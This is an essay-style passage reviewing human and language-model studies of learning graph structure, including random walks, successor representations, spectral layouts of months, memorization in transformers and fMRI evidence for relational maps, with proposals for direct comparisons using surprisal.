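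Afterwards, participants saw three objects at a time and judged which of two was closer to the third. They were right 67 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They took longer when the two objects had many neighbours, even though the extra links were irrelevant to the answer. Path length had little effect on response times once the analysis controlled for the number of neighbours. Searching outwards from each object would explain why extra neighbours slowed people down, whereas reading distances off a mental map would not.

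The participants also arranged the objects on a screen and drew links between them. Rmus and colleagues report an accuracy of 84 percent for the links. If this counts all 66 possible pairs of objects, as their comparison of adjacency matrices suggests, a person who drew no links would score 76 percent. The distances between objects on the screen are more informative. They correlated with distances in the graph at 0.40 on average, and still predicted the graph distances after the researchers accounted for the drawn links.

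Knowledge of physical places may have a similar form. Chrastil and Warren (2014), in *From Cognitive Maps to Cognitive Graphs*, let people explore a new environment freely. When the participants later had to reach particular places, they most often used routes and detours they had not travelled before. Among routes with the same number of links, they usually took the shortest. Chrastil and Warren propose that people remember links between places, labelled with local distances, which would explain both results without a single map of the whole environment.

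### Carrying structure over to a new graph

These tasks all use a graph that the person or model has just learned. Mark and colleagues (2020) tested whether knowledge of one graph helps people learn another graph of the same form. On the first day, 30 people learned two hexagonal graphs and another 30 learned two community graphs. On the second day, both groups learned a new hexagonal graph of 36 pictures from random pairs, but the researchers never showed them some of the links.

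Participants then judged which of two pictures was closer to a target. In the critical questions, the two were equally far away based on the links participants had seen, but one was closer on the complete graph. The group with experience of hexagonal graphs was right 54 percent of the time, and the other group 50 percent (p = 0.016, one-tailed). The difference came from a minority of participants, some of whom answered very reliably. Most participants showed no sign of filling in the missing links.

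In the researchers' simulations, a simple successor representation did worse than chance on these questions. Keeping only its seven strongest eigenvectors brought it above chance, because this smoothing partly fills the gaps. But a successor representation depends only on the current graph, so it can't explain why the previous day's graphs made a difference. There was also no untrained group on the second day, so the difference between the groups may have arisen partly because experience of community graphs hindered one group, and not only because experience of hexagonal graphs helped the other.

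In a second experiment, with 20 people in each group, the new graph had five communities of seven pictures. Participants had to reach a target by repeatedly choosing between two neighbours of the current picture or asking for two others. Those who had learned community graphs the day before needed about 9 to 12 fewer steps on average, depending on the distance to the target.

They also more often chose pictures that connect two communities, even when these led away from the target. This suggests that part of what they carried over was a rule of thumb to prefer the connecting pictures. The rule is useful in any community graph because it stops people from getting stuck in one cluster. To follow it, people must recognise the connecting pictures, but they don't need to know the way to the target.

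*The successor representation subserves hierarchical abstraction for goal-directed behavior* used the 15-node community graph from the experiments by Schapiro and colleagues as the floor plan of a virtual museum. After exclusions, the study had 120 online participants, who acted as guides and had to lead visitors to particular paintings in as few steps as possible. They never saw the plan, so they had to learn from their own movements which rooms formed a wing. Participants who were more sensitive to the communities also planned more hierarchically. However, unlike people who passively watch a walk, they chose their own movements and had a reason to learn the layout.

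### Matching the human tasks to the model tasks

The raw percentages are not comparable, because a person choosing between two pictures is right half the time by luck. A rough correction is to estimate the share of questions someone knew, assuming they guessed the rest. By this estimate, people knew 34 percent of the answers in the study by Rmus and colleagues, where they scored 67 percent, and 8 percent of the answers on missing links, where they scored 54 percent. For the open models, which scored 40 percent on the two-step rule, the estimate is 10 percent, assuming that they guessed among the three remaining words. Neither people nor these models were generally good at questions that went beyond what they had seen.

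| Task | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Judge which of two items is closer to a third | 67 percent correct | No matching test |
| Reach a target by moving along links | Fewer steps after practice on graphs of the same form | No matching test |
| Apply a rule learned from example pairs | No matching test | About 40 percent at best for open models on the 4×4 grid; above 80 percent for GPT-6.1-Terra with 32 demonstrations |
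| Draw or describe the graph | Distances on the screen correlate at 0.40 with the graph | Gemini models usually name the right size of grid |
| Learn a new graph after practice with others | Better if the earlier graphs had the same form | Better with demonstrations of the same or different forms |

The last row is the closest match, because both the people and the models had practised on graphs with other items. But the human comparison isolates the effect of the graph's form, because both groups had practised the same kinds of question. Demonstrations also teach a model what the task is, which is probably why demonstrations with a different form of graph help too. The equivalent comparison for models would be between demonstrations with the same form of graph and demonstrations with a different form. Matsutani and colleagues found that both improve accuracy, but they do not report a test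 of the difference between them.

Researchers could also give language models the distance questions from the human experiments. These questions have only two options, so a model could not succeed by eliminating words. Leaving some links out of the prompt would prevent it from relying only on links it had seen. Asking some questions immediately after the walk and others several hundred words later would show how long the layout remains usable.

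## Learning in a prompt, in the weights and over days

When Llama read pairs of neighbours from a shuffled week, it had two layouts for the seven words, the ordinary circle from its training and a new ring from the prompt. Only the ordinary circle remains when the model starts on a new text. People who learn a graph in the laboratory retain some of what they learned for at least a day, so it matters which kind of layout we compare with theirs. A network can acquire spectral features from the statistics of ordinary text, from repeated training on one graph, or from a prompt.

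### Circles from word statistics

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why the months lie on a circle inside language models and historical years lie along a curve. They start from word embedding models, which give each word one fixed vector based only on how often words occur near each other. If Pᵢⱼ is the probability of finding words i and j in the same stretch of text, and Pᵢ is the probability of finding word i, these models depend on a matrix M with the entries

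Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

An entry of M is positive if its two words occur together more often than by chance. After training, the words' coordinates are the leading eigenvectors of M, each multiplied by the square root of the absolute value of its eigenvalue.

Suppose that how often two months occur together depends only on the time between them, so January and March occur together as often as June and August. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry. Each row of M for the months is then the row above it shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of such a matrix are sine and cosine waves, like those of a ring's Laplacian. In Wikipedia, the association between months weakens roughly exponentially with the interval, so the wave that completes one cycle per year has the largest eigenvalue. Plotting the sine of that wave against its cosine gives the circle. Years don't wrap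 around, so their waves give an open curve instead, and the faster waves add ripples to it. The predicted shapes closely match both word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal vectors of a large language model.

The exponential decline also connects the months to the successor representation, one of the codes that neuroscientists have proposed. On a ring, the entries of the successor representation also fall off exponentially, once we add the contributions from both directions. In this theory, the inner products between months are therefore those of a successor representation on a 12-node ring, apart from a scale factor and a constant. The months then have the same axes as a purely spectral layout but different distances, because the circle can account for at most 63 percent of the spread instead of 100 percent.

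In their main test, Karkada and colleagues deleted every entry that related one month to another from a matrix for 25,000 Wikipedia words, then computed embeddings with 1,000 coordinates. The months still formed a circle in the right order, because many other words are seasonal. (The plot leaves out May, which is also a common verb.) "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and the reverse is true of "beach". The eigenvalue of the yearly wave grows with the number of seasonal words, whereas deleting 12 × 12 entries changes the matrix by a fixed amount. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from one to seventeen were not enough.

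A random walk on a ring has the same symmetry, because how often two items occur near each other depends only on the number of links between them. The same algebra therefore applies to graph tracing and to the human experiments. But these tasks use only 12 objects or 16 words, with no word like "ski" from outside the graph. All the evidence about an item's place comes from the other items on the graph, so a layout learned from a walk should be easier to damage by withholding links.

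A prompt can also bring out a layout the model learned in training. When the text makes clear that "May" is a month, the arrangement of the month vectors becomes more circular from layer to layer. Park and colleagues kept such layouts out of their main experiments by placing unrelated words on the graph at random.

### Training on a single graph

In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained networks from scratch on the links of one fixed graph. Given a node, each network had to predict a neighbour. No prompt contained the graph, so the network had to store it in its weights.

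A model could store a graph's links in two ways. In a lookup table, each node u has an arbitrary vector Φ(u), and a matrix W records the links, so the score for going from u to v is Φ(u)ᵀWΦ(v). In geometric memory, the score is Φ(u)·Φ(v), and the node vectors themselves reflect the graph.

One experiment tested whether a network stores a graph's links as a lookup table or in the similarity between its vectors for the nodes. The graph had up to 10,000 separate paths leading out from a central node. Given the far end of a path, the network had to name the node on that path next to the centre. With a lookup table, it would have to go back link by link, and training on the final answer alone gives no feedback on the steps in between. The networks trained on all the links and on three-quarters of the paths. On the remaining paths, they reached up to 100 percent accuracy, while a random guess among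 10,000 paths would be right once in 10,000 tries. The vectors for the far end of each path and the node next to the centre had become similar, so the network could find the answer with one comparison. The same similarity appeared when the networks trained only on links.

This task is much harder to learn from a prompt. In an earlier version, where every prompt listed a new graph, networks trained in the usual way guessed at random even on small graphs. Noroozizadeh and colleagues warn against applying conclusions from one setting to the other. The failure arises from how training proceeds, so it doesn't show that a prompt can't support a map. The network quickly learns to copy the next node from the listed links, and after that, training does little to teach it to choose the right path.

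The clearest spectral layout came from a simpler network that used one set of node vectors for both input and output. This network can't use an ordinary lookup table. Each node had 100 coordinates, far more than a small ring or a 4×4 grid needs, but the network used only two dimensions for either graph, and these matched the smoothest non-constant eigenvectors of the Laplacian. This result comes closer to the strong version of the geometry test than anything found in Llama or the human brain.

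The transformers' layouts were less orderly, and the researchers suspect that the transformers still rely partly on lookup. They also can't explain why a layout forms when a lookup table would fit the data as well, take no more space on graphs with few links, and be easier to find. A small network formed a lookup table in two training steps when its node vectors were frozen, but took 100 steps or more to form a layout when they weren't. This gap depends partly on the settings, because the lookup table formed at a learning rate of 0.1, which was too high for a layout to form.

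A network sometimes learns a graph's links without forming a layout. On a ring, a network that started with small random vectors and a learning rate of 0.01 formed a layout of the graph in its node vectors. One that started with large random vectors and a learning rate of 0.0001 learned the links equally well but kept its node vectors nearly at right angles to one another. Raising the learning rate or adding weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training, produced a layout.

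### When memorization leaves no map

In *When Does Geometry Emerge from Memorization in Transformers?*, Reddy, Manohar and Turlapaty (2026) found failures more often. They trained eight-layer transformers to predict a valid next node on 60-node graphs, then correlated the distances between the final vectors with the distances in the graph. All the models learned the links almost perfectly. The correlation was 0.63 on small-world graphs, in which most links join nearby nodes and a few are long shortcuts. It was 0.33 on graphs where every node had three one-way links, and 0.04 on one-way chains and cycles.

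Reddy and colleagues attribute the difference to symmetry. They argue that all the nodes of a cycle are interchangeable, so nothing forces the model to arrange them in any particular way. One of their control experiments counts against this. The nodes of a ring lattice, where each node links to the two nearest nodes on either side, are also interchangeable, yet the correlation was 0.56. Rewiring a tenth of the links destroyed the symmetry but raised the correlation only to 0.64, a change smaller than the variation between runs on the lattice.

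Overlap between successors explains the results better. Suppose that a node's vector does nothing but mark its valid successors. We can then calculate what the correlation would be:

| Graph of 60 nodes | Trained transformer | Vectors that only mark successors |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle with one-way links | 0.04 | None, since all distances are equal |
| Cycle with two-way links | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Ring lattice with four neighbours per node | 0.56 | 0.59 |

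Nodes up to four places apart in the lattice share a successor, while no two nodes in a one-way cycle do. A correlation of 0.56 therefore doesn't require a map of the whole ring, because single-step information would produce about the same value.

On the two-way cycle, nodes two places apart share a successor, but neighbours don't. A network that learns only to predict successors may therefore put nodes two places apart close together and neighbours far apart. Noroozizadeh and colleagues saw this zigzag in several of their networks and count it as a kind of geometric memory, since it follows the graph's eigenvectors that vary most between neighbours. The correlation used by Reddy and colleagues would largely miss it, so the two groups' disagreement is partly about what counts as geometry.

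The zigzag also offers a way to compare people with trained networks. Neighbour mixing and drifting context both pull neighbours together, whether or not they share successors. On a ring or a square grid, neighbours never have a neighbour in common, so a brain that had learned only to predict the next picture could show the zigzag instead. Community graphs can't reveal this difference, because most neighbours within a community have several other neighbours in common.

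### Learning how to build a map

Weights can also store a general method for making maps. Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, trained GPT-2, a transformer with 124 million parameters, on a million random walks over 4×4 grids. Each walk gave the nodes new two-letter names, so the model couldn't memorise where any name belonged and had to work out each map from the text it was reading. The walks also named the direction of every move, which graph tracing doesn't do.

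In layer 7, the nodes' vectors formed a clear grid, and from layer 8 a linear probe could predict their coordinates with an R² of about 0.93. The researchers then erased the vectors for all the past direction words at the input to one layer at a time. When they did this in the early layers, the model almost never completed loops of 4 to 12 steps correctly. When they did it at layer 8 or later, the model always completed them correctly, so by then it had combined the directions into a position. In the last two layers, the vectors clustered by which moves the nodes allow instead of by position. For example, the inner nodes, which allow all four moves, formed one cluster.

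The model's accuracy was 100 percent after two or three steps, fell to 71 percent around step 11, and rose above 96 percent beyond step 30. Early on, it tended to predict a step back to the previous node, which is always valid. After 30 steps, a walk has visited each node about twice on average. Llama needs about 1,000 words to put 90 percent of its probability on valid neighbours, but it gets no directions and had no training specifically on grids.

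Baumgartner and colleagues also trained models to produce shortest paths. These models formed no clean map and depended on the direction words through all 12 layers, even after further training with random walks in the prompt. The researchers conclude that exploration encourages maps and pursuing a goal encourages shortcuts. However, training scored the shortest-path models only on the path they produced, so they never had to predict the walks. The difference could therefore come from what the models had to predict and not only from the kind of route they saw.

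Llama plausibly has this arrangement too, with a method in its weights and a map in the prompt. But a prompt limits how much experience the model can use. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* only reports measurements up to the length of text each model was trained on.

### Exposure and delay in people

People saw each item about as often as Llama did:

| Learner | Exposure to each item | Time of measurement |
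|---|---|---|
| Llama on a 4×4 grid, Park and colleagues | About 88 appearances | While reading |
| People pressing keys, Kahn and colleagues | About 100 responses | During the walk |
| Patients with electrodes, Tacikowski and colleagues | About 120 presentations | During the walks and just after |
| People in the scanner, Garvert and colleagues | 133 presentations | A day later |

The similar numbers reflect the researchers' choices, not how much exposure the learners needed. They also do not distinguish learning in a prompt from learning in the weights, since the small networks formed a layout in 100 or 200 training steps, which is in the same range. The speed of those networks depends on a learning rate that the researchers set. Reddy and colleagues trained for 10,000 passes through the data to make sure learning had finished.

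Testing after a delay is more informative. The patients' cells and the reaction times changed during the walk or shortly afterwards, so some of the change could depend on recent experience that was still active in the brain. Garvert and colleagues scanned people a day after the walk and showed them only a random sequence that day. A language model with only that random sequence in its prompt would have lost whatever it had learned from the walk.

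### A map that appeared between two scans

*An abstract relational map emerges in the human medial prefrontal cortex* studied learning over more days. Twenty-three people learned two arrangements of the same 17 everyday objects on a graph with 24 links. A blue or red background indicated which arrangement applied. Both arrangements used the same graph structure, but the distances between objects in one were unrelated to those in the other.

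Training took three days and was mostly deliberate. Participants memorised pairs, found routes to target objects and judged which of two objects was closer to a third. Each day they could earn money for correct answers. Only a small part of the training was a random walk of 100 steps, during which participants judged the objects' orientation. The first scan came the day after training ended, and the second came one to seven days later.

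The researchers used fMRI adaptation to look for each arrangement in brain activity. In the left medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex, the response to an object depended on its distance from the preceding one when the analysis combined the arrangement that applied at that moment with the other one (p = 0.03 in a mask of the entorhinal cortex and subiculum, and p = 0.053 in a larger mask).

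To find a map independent of the objects, the researchers examined moments when the background changed. If a bed appeared on red and then a ring on blue, they measured the distance between the bed's place in the red arrangement and the ring's place in the blue one. A region that responds to this distance represents places on the graph, whichever objects occupy them. They found such a region in the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, and the effect came mainly from the second scan. The increase was about half a standard deviation across participants (p = 0.02). It also appeared in a region taken from an earlier study (p = 0.03).

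A second analysis, which compared patterns of activity, gave the same result (p = 0.005). This adds less support than it seems to, because the researchers used the same scans and chose voxels where the first analysis had shown an increase.

They attribute the change to consolidation, the reorganization of memories over time. But participants also got practice during the first scan, when they saw 544 objects, switched often between the arrangements, and earned money for correct judgements of distance. Their accuracy was higher in the second scan. A group that waited several days before its first scan would show whether time alone was enough. The delay also varied between participants, but the study didn't sample it finely enough to show how the map develops.

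In the first scan, the temporal lobe already had a signal that varied with distance, so the brain didn't start with a list of pairs and turn it into a map later. Between the scans, a map appeared that no longer depended on particular objects. This doesn't closely match the trained networks, in which a lookup table can form quickly and a layout takes longer.

That kind of independence is closer to the method Baumgartner and colleagues' model had stored in its weights, which worked with any names. But their model was trained on a million grids, while these participants learned one graph with two sets of positions. The study didn't test whether the prefrontal map would help anyone learn a third arrangement. It found no similar increase in the entorhinal cortex, where Mark and colleagues had found activity patterns shared between hexagonal grids, but the scanner picks up only a weak signal there.

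Even after all this training, people still seemed to work through the links. They took longer to answer when more links separated the object they chose from the target. Distance might have mattered less if they had simply compared two positions, as the networks trained on separate paths could do. But longer distances could also be harder to compare on a mental map, so response times alone aren't enough to determine how people chose.

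### Is one session more like a prompt or like training?

The brain keeps no exact record of 1,596 pictures to look through again, so a map that lasts until the next day must be stored in the connections between neurons. Garvert and colleagues therefore measured something closer to learning in the weights than to learning in a prompt.

A session also resembles a prompt in that people learn the new relations in under an hour without forgetting what the objects are. In the Tolman-Eichenbaum machine, fast connections support this kind of learning, and retrieval from them is close to transformer attention over a prompt. The human session may therefore combine the speed of learning in a prompt with the persistence of learning in the weights, which no single process in an ordinary language model does.

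This makes the delayed scans a poor match for Park and colleagues' experiment. A fairer test would be to fine-tune a language model on one walk (continue its training on that text), then present the words in random order, with no walk in the prompt, and measure their vectors. Researchers could vary the number of training steps and check whether neighbours come together, zigzag or stay unrelated, and whether the words' ordinary meanings survive.

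Reaction times and single-cell recordings taken during a walk on the graph are more comparable to a model's processing of a prompt. Even then, people must hold what they have seen in memory, while a transformer can attend directly to vectors from hundreds of words earlier.

### What the learners know beforehand

The words that Park and colleagues used already had precise meanings in Llama, and those meanings still dominated its early layers. The networks of Noroozizadeh and colleagues started with random vectors, so they had no existing meanings to override, and neither did the model that was given new two-letter names.

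People's starting points vary in the same way. The key combinations used by Kahn and colleagues have little meaning of their own. The patients with electrodes saw pictures of people that already evoked strong responses in some of their cells. The prefrontal study used everyday objects of similar familiarity and complexity, with a random selection in random places for each participant. Random placement keeps existing similarities between objects from resembling the graph on average across a group, but it doesn't remove them from any one person's brain, where a bed and a chair may evoke similar activity wherever the experimenter puts them.

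The best remedy is to measure the same items before and after learning. Tacikowski and colleagues did this with the patients, and researchers can do it in a language model by tracking the items' vectors as the prompt grows. Garvert and colleagues scanned participants only once, after learning, so their map depends more on the items having been placed in the graph at random.

An experimenter could compare people with Llama by showing people the same ring of shuffled days of the week and scanning their brains before, just after and a week later. If the last scan showed both the new ring and the usual circle of days, people would have kept both layouts for a week, whereas Llama can keep both only while the shuffled pairs remain in its prompt.

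### The same walk for people and models

No published study appears to have given people and language models the same random walks and compared their errors. Demircan and colleagues came closest by using a graph from the human experiments, but they generated new walks and had no human responses to compare with the model's predictions.

Such a study would need a common measure, because people press keys and models output probabilities. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) describes one option, surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability a model assigns to the next item. Researchers commonly assume that people respond more slowly to items with higher surprisal, and the measure has predicted graded effects in sentence reading and word learning.

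On the community graph, a learner that knows the exact transition probabilities assigns 1/4 to each of four neighbours, so every move has a surprisal of 2 bits and crossings between communities shouldn't be slower than moves within them. The memory-error model in *Abstract representations of events arise from mental errors in learning and memory*, with its parameter set to the average value for people, gives 2.6 bits for a move from a border node to an inner node and 3.2 bits for a crossing. If Llama's surprisal were also higher for crossings, it would share an error with people, and good overall accuracy could hide that error.

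Recent repetition could produce the same difference, so the test would have to include Hamiltonian walks, as the human experiments did. It should also use several models and more than one version of the prompt. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* cautions that surprisal varies between models and with small changes in the input, and that larger models don't necessarily predict human reading times better.

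Each person in these experiments can receive a different walk, which allows a stricter comparison between people and models. Researchers could give a model one participant's exact sequence and test whether its surprisal predicts that person's slow responses better than its surprisal on another participant's sequence from the same graph. If so, the model and the person would be responding similarly to the particular order of events, beyond what the shape of the graph explains.
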